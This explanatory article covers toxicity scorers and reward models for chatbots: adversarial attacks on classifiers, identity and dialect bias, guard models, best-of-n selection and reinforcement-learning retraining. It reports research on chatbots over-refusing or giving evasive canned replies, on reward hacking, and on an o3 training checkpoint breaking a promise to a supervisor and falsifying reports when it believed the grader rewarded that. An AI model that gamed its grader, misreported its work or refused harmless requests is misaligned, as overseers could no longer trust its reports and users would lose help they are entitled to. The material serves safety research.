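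Chatbots produce replies that are offensive only because of the user's message more often than a random sample of forum comments suggests, because hostile users invite agreement. Filtering with a scorer that reads only the reply increases the share of these cases among the offensive replies that remain. If 80 of 100 offensive drafts are offensive by themselves and 20 only because of the user's message, such a scorer might catch 72 of the first group and none of the second. Of the 28 offensive drafts left, 20 would depend on the message, raising their share from 20% to 71%. A scorer for a chatbot should therefore read the user's message, and its training data should include replies that are offensive only because of that message.

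### Training on deliberately hard examples

Since such examples are rare in ordinary data, researchers have paid people to write them. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier on 1,000 successful attacks, then asked workers to write messages that both the new and old versions would mark as safe. They ran three rounds of this, and the workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

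Profanity appeared in only 1.2% to 2.6% of the attacks, depending on the round, compared with 18.2% of ordinary offensive messages, which other workers had written without a classifier to beat. The attacks relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world. A classifier trained on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages had an F1 of 0.42 on the attacks, while one trained on 3,000 attacks reached 0.68.

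However, the hardened classifier's F1 on the original Wikipedia test fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Its recall rose from 82% to 86%, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%, so it wrongly flagged more ordinary comments. A developer could move the threshold to recover some of that precision, but the classifier would then miss more offensive comments.

The researchers next showed workers part of a friendly conversation and asked for an offensive reply that the classifier would mark as safe. This made the classifier easier to beat again, with an average score of 2.89 out of 5. In one example, a person mentions a love of reading, and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply contains no offensive word, and a scorer given only the reply has little basis for flagging it.

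Dinan and colleagues trained several models on 3,000 of these contextual attacks. A network that marked which words belonged to the conversation and which to the reply achieved an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.59 when it saw only the reply. Without the markers, adding the conversation raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.61. A much simpler model, which averages the meanings of all the words, fell from 0.37 to 0.24 when given the conversation, probably because the earlier words outweighed the reply. Seeing the conversation therefore helped most when the model could tell it apart from the reply.

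### Harmless language that scores badly

Scorers also make systematic mistakes about particular groups. In an early evaluation by Perspective's own developers, described by Hartmann and colleagues, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The cause lies partly in the training data, because words for minority groups often appear in abuse. Suppose a tenth of training comments are toxic, and a certain identity word appears in 4% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. If a model knows only that a comment contains the word, its best estimate of the chance of toxicity is

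$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.04}{0.1 \times 0.04 + 0.9 \times 0.005} = 0.47$$

compared with 0.10 for an average comment. The estimate is correct for the training data but unfair to anyone who uses the word to describe themselves.

Dialect has a similar effect. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on several widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Contrary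 to the researchers' expectations, the annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of posts in the dialect.

Scorers also misread reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which four hate-speech detectors correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The same detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Ordinary swearing is common in innocent text, but the training data contained few friendly uses of slurs. Counterspeech, which argues against a hateful remark, causes a related problem because it often names the target group or repeats the claim it rejects. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective labelled counterspeech as hateful.

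The opposite error, missing abuse, occurs in languages with less training data. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Lowering the threshold would catch more Hindi abuse but also block more harmless Hindi text.

Evidence on reward models trained on comparisons is more mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 messages, each with a better and a worse reply, in mainstream American English and in an automatic translation into African American English. The models picked the better reply four percentage points less often on the translated text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the reply that supplied a PIN higher in African American English.

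All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the automatic translations. But on pairs of texts that people had written or translated, only six significantly preferred mainstream English, while nine significantly preferred African American English. Awkward wording may have lowered the automatic translations' scores, since speakers of the dialect had rated them as moderately natural. However, the human-written texts were not replies to any message, which is an unusual input for a reward model. The drop in accuracy is better supported, though it also depends on the translations.

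### What a biased score does when it picks the reply

Bias in a threshold filter changes the outcome only for replies that score near the threshold, but bias in a ranking can affect every message. Suppose a user makes a hostile remark about gay people. Half the chatbot's drafts answer the remark and name the group, and the other half avoid the subject. The drafts are equally good, but the scorer takes off one standard deviation for naming the group. If scores otherwise vary at random along a bell curve, an answer that names the group is chosen 24% of the time with two drafts and about 15% with eight. An unbiased scorer would choose such an answer half the time.

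Such a system would rarely send replies that confront prejudice, even though the chatbot had written good ones. This could contribute to the evasiveness that Ganguli and colleagues saw in their harmlessness-ranked chatbot. If the scorer also reads the user's message, as it should, its bias can also affect how it treats the user. Someone who writes in African American English or mentions being gay may receive the fallback reply more often than other users, even when the drafts are harmless.

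Developers can test for this by changing only an identity word or the dialect and comparing the scores. Comparing the replies the system finally selects is a better test, because whether a small difference in score changes the selection depends on the other candidates.

### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to judge messages and replies for safety. These models can judge a complete reply or check it word by word as the chatbot writes. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, names Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard as the strongest for multilingual use. Qwen3Guard's developers say it covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard's say it covers 17, although Sabadin and colleagues note that much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated English.

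A guard doesn't need slow, explicit reasoning to do well, at least on the tests in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). The paper compares ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter model that outputs only a label, with a larger guard that first writes out its reasoning. ResponseGuard averaged slightly higher on harmful replies, 77.31 against 76.56. It led on the two largest text benchmarks, while the reasoning guards were narrowly ahead on three smaller ones. The benchmarks usually cover harm in general, including dangerous instructions, so a guard with a high score may still miss a chatbot agreeing with a bigot.

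Guards can also do poorly when a developer's definition of harm differs from theirs. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested older guards on about 7,000 pairs of messages and replies, counting a reply as harmful if it complied with a malicious request. By this definition, 3.6% of the pairs were harmful.

| Guard, reading message and reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
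|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| WildGuard, as released | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, after further training | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard, after further training | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Further training on the researchers' own labels made a large difference. Seeing the reply mattered too. All five classifiers they trained had a precision below 50% when they read only the user's message, so more than half the exchanges they blocked were safe. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest, at 7%. The researchers did not test the classifiers on the reply alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the message contributes.

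The trained classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance after reading 30% of the reply, so they can stop many harmful replies early. Early stopping may work less well for insults, because an insult can come in the last sentence, while compliance with a dangerous request tends to show in the opening words.

Toxicity scorers remain weak on context and language. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most systems for detecting toxic comments still judge each one in isolation. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) addresses both weaknesses with Reddit threads in six languages. A language model labelled about 125,000 comments for training, and native speakers labelled almost 3,000 for testing. The labels record what each comment implies about whom, given the conversation. Language models predicted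 these labels better than chance but made many mistakes, though this task is harder than deciding whether a comment is toxic.

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five openly available systems, including two current guard models, could separate hateful statements from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but performance on Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters stayed near chance, so the gap between languages widened.

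### Picking the harmless reply out of many

Best-of-*n* selection needs a scorer that can find the best reply in a group, but most tests of reward models compare only two replies. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests scorers on both pairs and groups. The replies came from 14 language models answering real users' messages, including about 1,000 that tried to provoke harmful answers, and GPT-4 graded them. In the harder group test, a scorer passed only if it ranked the better reply above each of at least two worse ones. The table gives the share of harmlessness tests that some of the scorers passed.

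| Scorer | Type | Two replies | Several replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Language-model judge | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Trained on comparisons | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on comparisons | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Language-model judge | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Much of the drop comes from having to get more comparisons right. A scorer that gets 81% of comparisons right, with independent errors, would score the better reply above two worse ones 0.81² = 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's result. Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop is larger than this calculation would predict for two worse replies. The harder test is still more useful, because its scores generally predicted results better than the pairwise scores did when Zhou and colleagues used the reward models to choose among five replies on other benchmarks.

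GPT-4's grades are an imperfect standard. People agreed with them on only 78% of a sample of harmlessness pairs, and the grades may be biased towards the closely related GPT-4o. The scorers also date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

The benchmark exposed two problems that a developer should check for in newer scorers. Among the leading models, those that ranked higher for judging helpfulness tended to rank lower for judging harmlessness (correlation −0.57). Some language-model judges also gave neutral answers when asked to compare harmful replies, apparently because of their own safety training, so they may fail to filter out an insult even when the alternative is a refusal.

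## What happens when the score is used to retrain the chatbot?

Retraining uses the score to change the chatbot's weights. The usual method is the policy gradient, which makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The aim is to increase the expected reward, the average score of the replies the chatbot would write:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A(x, y)$$

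Here *p*(*x*) is how often users send the message *x*, and *A*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answering it with *y*. The reward for a given reply doesn't depend on the chatbot's weights, so a change in the weights can raise *J* only through the probabilities. The direction of steepest increase, or gradient, is therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y A(x, y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up this sum, because the number of possible replies is astronomical. Nor is it yet an average that a developer could estimate from a sample. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so a developer can replace ∇π with π∇log π:

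$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ A(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Retraining uses an average over replies that the chatbot writes, which the developer can estimate by generating some replies, scoring them and averaging the results. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum, and the reply's score applies equally to every word. When the chatbot writes an insult, training therefore makes the harmless words in it less likely too.

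The last step is to subtract the average reward *b* from each score:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( A(x_i, y_i) - b \right) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Subtracting a constant from the score doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all replies add up to one and the gradient of one is zero. But it does reduce noise. If every reply scored between 9 and 10, the unadjusted rule would make every sampled reply, good or bad, more likely, and the differences between them would show only after many drafts.

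Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a message, each with probability 1/3, and the scorer gives them +0.8, +0.1 and −0.9. The average is exactly zero. If the chatbot stores a number *z* for each reply and converts these into probabilities in the usual way, as *e*ᶻ divided by the sum over all three, the gradient for each *z* is the reply's probability times its score minus the average. One update with a step size of 1 gives:

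| Candidate reply | Score minus average | Change in *z* | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | +0.27 | 42% |
| Dull | +0.1 | +0.03 | 34% |
| Insulting | −0.9 | −0.30 | 24% |

The average score has risen to +0.16, so the dull reply now scores below average. A second update lowers its probability to 31%, although its score is still positive. The helpful reply rises to 52% and the insult falls to 17%.

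Each change is multiplied by the reply's probability, so the probability of a rare reply hardly changes. Training on friendly conversations would therefore do little to reduce insults that the chatbot writes only when provoked. The scorer also can't supply better replies, so the reward can't reinforce polite disagreement if the chatbot never drafts any.

### Retraining a contaminated chatbot

Cai and colleagues applied this method to a chatbot that had learned offensive language. Their scorer is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. It reads the user's message in both directions, gives more weight to the important words, and condenses the result into a vector *v*. It then reads the reply, taking in *v* again at every word:

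$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}\left(h_{t-1},\, [e_t, v]\right)$$

Here *e*ₜ is the current word, *h*ₜ is the summary so far, and GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a formula whose gates control how much of the old summary to keep. A final layer turns the summary into a score between −1 and 1. The simpler approach of joining the message and the reply into one text works badly for recurrent networks, which tend to lose information from early in a long text.

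The researchers used 10,000 Chinese-language exchanges between users and the chatbot SimSimi, along with 11,000 tweets from Nazi accounts. People labelled the offensive replies, but the researchers don't explain how the tweets became pairs of messages and replies. The scorer has 2.1 million parameters, while the BERT model they compared it with has 156 million. On the SimSimi data, the scorer had a higher F1 than BERT (64.3% against 60.8%) but a lower accuracy (92.4% against 94.5%).

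The researchers contaminated a chatbot by training it on all the data, including the offensive replies. In each round of retraining, the chatbot generated three replies to each message, and the scorer rated them. If any of the three scored below zero, the researchers updated the chatbot's weights with the policy gradient. They also tried a variant that rewarded or penalised only the first candidate, which was the most probable reply according to the chatbot.

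After 10 rounds, the variant's offence rate was 16.7%, compared with 58% for the ordinary method. The researchers also tracked fluency with an adapted version of BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. BLEU fell under both methods, but less under the variant. This is plausible because the variant leaves alone the two candidates that don't count toward the offence rate, and so changes the chatbot less.

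However, the experiment is seriously flawed because the researchers retrained and tested the chatbot on the same messages, which were those in the test set that had triggered offensive replies. The results therefore show how quickly the chatbot stopped replying offensively to messages it had been retrained on, but not how it would reply to new ones.

The offence rate is also odd, because the printed formula divides the number of offensive replies by the number of normal replies instead of all replies. Under that formula, a rate of 16.7% means that 14.3% of all replies were offensive, and 58% means 36.7%. But every message in the experiment had originally drawn an offensive reply, so the formula would divide by zero at the start. Either the formula or the description of the experiment must be wrong.

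The printed training objective can't be right either. It multiplies each reply's contribution by 1 if the reply is normal and by 0 if it is offensive, so an offensive reply has no direct effect on the weights. The variant uses only the first candidate, and the researchers chose messages for which that candidate was offensive, so under the printed formula the variant would have had nothing to learn from at the start. According to the text, the variant penalises offensive replies, so the formula is probably a misprint.

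The scorer's results contain similar errors. The reported figures for one rival scorer are a precision of 40.96%, a recall of 50.34% and an F1 of 50.56%, which is impossible because F1 can't exceed both precision and recall. The scorer's printed loss function also takes the logarithm of a score that can be negative, where the logarithm is undefined.

Because of these errors, the gap between 16.7% and 58% is weak evidence for the variant, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of what retraining can achieve. The researchers present retraining as an alternative to restoring an earlier version of the chatbot, but they didn't compare the two.

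### Three detectors in one reward

A larger experiment used new test messages and a stronger scorer. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024) retrained a 90-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. To find messages that would provoke it, they tried 1.5 million comments from 4chan's political board. About 14% drew a toxic reply, which gave them some 210,000 messages to use.

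Their reward model combines three detectors. Google's Perspective API looks for explicit toxicity, Microsoft's ToxiGen HateBERT looks for implied toxicity, and ToxDialogDefender, which the researchers trained themselves, reads the reply together with the conversation. The system combines the first two through a fitted formula for the probability *P* that a reply is toxic:

$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P} = -0.99 + 5.46\, s + 1.09\, t - 2.08\, u$$

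Here *s* is Perspective's score, and *t* and *u* are HateBERT's outputs for "toxic" and "not toxic". If Perspective scores a reply 0.1 but HateBERT's outputs are *t* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1, *P* is 0.58 and the reply counts as toxic. The combination helps because the detectors have different weaknesses. Perspective's F1 was 0.92 on ordinary toxic comments but only 0.58 on implied toxicity.

If this formula finds nothing wrong, ToxDialogDefender determines the final score, which is −1 for a toxic reply and +1 for any other. It had an F1 of 0.79 on its test set, and one of its difficulties was recognising agreement with a toxic comment, which a scorer needs context to catch.

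The researchers trained the chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient that limits how far each update can move the policy. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot π₀:

$$R = A - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

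The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers set λ to 0.2. They tested three training versions, which differed in the share of messages known to provoke toxic replies and in how the chatbot chose its words.

| Training | Toxic replies | Coherence | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.91% | 0.988 | 0.816 |
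| 20% provocations, most probable words | 10.89% | 0.990 | 0.825 |
| 20% provocations, words drawn at random | 4.90% | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| 50% provocations, most probable words | 5.87% | 0.991 | 0.847 |

This pattern is consistent with how policy gradient training works. A chatbot that always picks the most probable words writes only one reply to each message, so it never tries a better one. Choosing words at random, weighted by probability, produces different replies whose rewards can be compared. More provocations help because the chatbot has to produce offensive replies during training before the reward can make them rarer.

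The fall from 23.91% to 4.9% is large, but the researchers don't describe a separate measure of toxicity. They apparently used the same detectors to supply the reward and to measure the result. If so, any kind of offensive output the detectors routinely missed would have counted as a success.

### Why the chatbot became evasive

Training produced the best policies after 10 to 20 passes. As it continued towards 100 passes, the chatbot's replies depended less on the user's message, and it kept giving variations of "I'm not sure what you're talking about". The coherence and grammar measures do little to prevent this, since the sentence is grammatical and could follow almost anything.

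The reward allows this behaviour because it is +1 for every reply that the detectors do not flag. A careful objection to a racist remark gets no more reward than a claim not to understand it. The objection is also riskier, because it may name the group under attack and trigger a detector.

The stock sentence probably spreads because the chatbot uses the same weights for every reply. Each reward for using it after one message also makes it more likely after others. The sentence is safe after almost any message, whereas an objection to a specific remark is useful only for that remark and others like it.

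In theory, the KL penalty should have prevented this. For a given message, the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{A(x, y)/\lambda}$$

With rewards of +1 and −1 and λ = 0.2, this divides the odds of a toxic reply by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. All the clean replies have the same reward, so their proportions relative to one another don't change. If the original chatbot wrote three thoughtful replies for every evasive one, the ideal policy would too. The evasiveness therefore came from training that did not reach this ideal policy, and the researchers observed that the chatbot had moved too far from its starting point.

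An earlier dialogue experiment also shows the value and limits of the penalty. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots on about 45,000 recorded exchanges, with rewards for behaviour such as asking questions or making the user laugh. Without a KL penalty, a chatbot rewarded for asking questions asked only questions and made each one as long as it could. The penalty kept its language plausible.

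Even so, the retrained chatbots repeated themselves more than the original model. People who talked to the chatbots rated each one on five qualities, including fluency and diversity, using seven-point scales. The ratings added up to 16.0 for the original model, 12.2 for the better of two versions with the KL penalty and 8.7 for the version without it. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that scored well.

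Larger models have a similar problem, called over-refusal, in which they turn down harmless requests after safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examined models trained on examples that paired toxic requests with refusals. Two models of seven and eight billion parameters resisted over 90% of attacks after this training, but models trained this way refused more than 20% of requests that only looked toxic. Early in training and midway through, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request reached about 10%. According to the paper, this happens because learning to refuse one request also raises the chance of refusing others that the model represents similarly.

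These models learned from example refusals rather than a reward, so a badly designed reward isn't the only cause of over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can reject harmless requests even when all their training labels are correct, and that existing remedies give little insight into why.

### Rewards that make an empty reply costly

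A developer can reduce the incentive to be evasive by rewarding quality as well as safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. One scorer rates a reply's safety *s* from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The table applies this to three replies to the user who called everyone from the next valley a born thief. The ratings are invented.

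| Candidate reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward of ±1 for toxicity alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1 | 0.06 |
| Says it isn't sure what the user means | 1.00 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.10 |
| Disagrees, and asks whether something was stolen | 0.95 | 0.80 | +1 | 0.76 |

Multiplying the scores gives the evasive reply barely more reward than the offensive one. The helpfulness scorer also counts indirect help, such as a reasoned refusal or a constructive alternative, so the chatbot can earn a high reward without doing what the user asked.

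Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by testing two models, otherwise trained the same way, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer replies when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe replies otherwise. Its safe replies were also more helpful. More than half of the prompts concerned illegal activity, and hate speech was only one of several other topics, so the results are indirect evidence about offensive conversation.

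Multiplying the scores can also be too lenient. A reply with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.5 could earn 0.5, more than a completely safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.3. For serious offences, the safety scorer has to give values close to zero, or the developer has to keep a separate filter.

Another approach is to use different rewards for different prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts so that it wouldn't collapse into refusing everything. On harmful prompts, the reward for the answer was one minus the highest score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. On harmless prompts, it was a rating of helpfulness.

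They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that drafts a group of replies to each prompt, here eight, and compares each reward with the group's own average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

For the three replies scored +0.8, +0.1 and −0.9, this gives about +1.15, +0.14 and −1.29. If all the replies get the same reward, the weights don't change, except through any KL penalty.

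Kim and Kumar also rewarded harmful content in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so that it would explore how a request might be dangerous before deciding whether to refuse. When they applied one combined reward to the reasoning and the answer, the model began to produce harmful reasoning for harmless prompts too, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. The training worked once they applied a separate reward to each part. On a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, the final model scored 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.892 for one trained only on the safety of its answers.

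*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) extends the same idea to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model earns separate rewards for recognising that the prompt is harmless, answering consistently with that reasoning, and giving a useful answer, so it gains nothing by refusing whenever a prompt contains alarming words.

### Writing the safe reply into the training data

A developer can also train the chatbot directly on example replies, without using a reward. In Xu and colleagues' version, called "baked-in" safety, they ran a safety classifier over the training conversations and replaced the reply with a change of subject wherever the classifier flagged either the last message or the reply. They then trained the chatbot to predict the new replies in the ordinary way. In one example, a user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply is also hateful. In the edited conversation,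 the chatbot instead suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops.

Unlike a policy gradient, this method can teach the chatbot a reply that it would never have drafted. It also lets the developer decide whether the chatbot gives evasive replies, and control how common they are by changing how often the rewritten examples appear in training. The table shows the effect on Reddit conversations and on friendly conversations between crowdworkers.

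| Weight of rewritten examples | Reddit replies flagged as offensive | Subject changed on Reddit | Subject changed in friendly conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% |

The chatbot learned to tell the two settings apart, and its evasions hardly affected friendly users. On Reddit, however, the safest version changed the subject about twice as often as the data would justify, since a similar filter had flagged only about 30% of Reddit training examples. A smaller chatbot that was trained on the rewritten replies from the start changed the subject too often even in friendly conversations. The researchers adjusted the mixture in later training to correct this.

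On the hostile test dialogues, retraining the chatbot with baked-in safety raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 75.6%, while using the same classifier as a separate filter raised it to 87.2%. The filter has an advantage because it checks the actual message and reply, whereas the retrained chatbot must generalise from examples of what the classifier flagged. Xu and colleagues saw closing this gap as an important next step.

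### Retraining compared with selection

Retraining can do more than selection when nearly every draft is offensive, because it can change the drafts themselves. In the earlier hard-message example, 90% of drafts were offensive, and choosing from eight with a perfect scorer still failed 43% of the time. With rewards of ±1 and λ = 0.2, the ideal policy would cut the odds of an offensive reply from 9:1 to about 1:2,400. Real training falls well short of that, as the 4.9% that Villate-Castillo and colleagues reached suggests.

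This strength also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer wrongly marks every reply that names a minority group as toxic, the ideal policy divides the odds of those replies by 22,000 too. A filter with the same fault would block them, but the chatbot could still write them, so correcting the filter would be enough to let them through. To undo the retraining, the developer has to train the chatbot again or return to an earlier version. Selection can also exploit a scorer's errors, as the next section explains, but only among replies that the original chatbot would plausibly draft.

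Villate-Castillo and colleagues object that a filter leaves the toxicity in the chatbot's weights. This matters mainly for chatbots that other people can download. For a developer who controls the whole service, the results of Xu and colleagues support starting with a filter, and retraining makes most sense for messages where the filter keeps rejecting every draft. Villate-Castillo and colleagues don't compare retraining with using their reward model to filter the original chatbot's replies, which would have tested this directly.

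### Learning what the grader wants

Unlike a small chatbot, a capable model might learn from its rewards that a grader exists and what it rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. BlenderBot doesn't need such beliefs to learn its stock reply, because training can reinforce a high-scoring sentence even if the chatbot has no concept of a score.

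Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score from its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers changed what two copies of a model believed by training them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

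They first checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or the company's leadership. The method mostly identified which of these each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users often still sided with the grader. They then applied it to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task it could complete only by breaking the promise. At an early stage of training, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

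The trend was less consistent for neutral choices of programming style. On two of the four main sets of programming tasks, the late model chose the style the grader favored clearly more often than the early model did, but the evidence from the other two was mixed. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They didn't study offensive language, and o3's training rewarded ability at tasks instead of politeness.

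Still, the result suggests a risk for chatbots trained against a toxicity scorer. Such a chatbot could learn to avoid insults because it expects a scorer to check its replies, and then behave worse when it expects none. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, because the chatbot would expect a grader during a test. The method of Højmark and colleagues could reveal it. A developer could teach one copy of the chatbot that graders reward courtesy and another that they reward bluntness, then check whether both stay civil to the same hostile users.

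## Does choosing from more candidates keep making replies better?

Drafting more candidates raises the average score of the reply that the system sends, but it doesn't necessarily make the reply better. Choosing the highest score favors replies that the scorer overrates as well as replies that are good. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this the winner's curse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

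### How much the top score exaggerates

Suppose the true quality *q* of a chatbot's drafts follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an independent error *e* with the same distribution, so the score *s* = *q* + *e* has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 numbers from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the top score among 16 drafts averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is quality:

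$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The selected reply therefore has an average quality of 1.25, and the other 1.25 points of its score are error.

| Drafts | Average top score | Average true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

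Quality keeps rising with more candidates, because with errors of this kind a higher score always means a higher expected quality. But a developer who looked only at the scores would think the improvement was twice as large as it is.

### Errors that make more drafts harmful

Other kinds of error break that link. Suppose a reply is either good, with quality 1, or bad, with quality 0. A score of *s* can come from a good reply with an error of *s* − 1 or from a bad reply with an error of *s*. If *p* is the probability density of the error, seeing the score multiplies the odds that the reply is good by *p*(*s* − 1)/*p*(*s*). The table gives this factor for three distributions. Large errors are very rare in the normal distribution, less rare in the Laplace and fairly common in the Cauchy.

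| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, a very high score is almost proof of a good reply. With Laplace errors, higher scores eventually stop being stronger evidence of a good reply, so quality levels off as the number of drafts grows. With Cauchy errors, the highest scores are the least informative, and the selected reply eventually becomes no better than a random draft. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these three outcomes hold for families of error distributions, provided that quality has an upper limit and the errors don't depend on quality.

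Even normal errors can do harm if they are larger for bad replies than for good ones. The highest scores then go mostly to bad replies that were overrated by chance, and choosing the top-scoring draft can be worse than picking one at random. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, quality fell at large *n* even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Toxicity scorers could plausibly have this fault, since they may score polite replies consistently but give insults in unusual words scores anywhere from very bad to perfect.

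A scorer can also make the same mistake every time, such as overrating evasive replies, as the harmlessness scorer of Ganguli and colleagues seems to have done. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a similar problem in models that Anthropic had retrained for helpfulness and harmlessness, which gave canned answers such as "I can't answer that". The researchers told their raters to choose the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies, and these models' harmlessness ratings fell late in training. The researchers suspect the ratings fell because the models were becoming more evasive.

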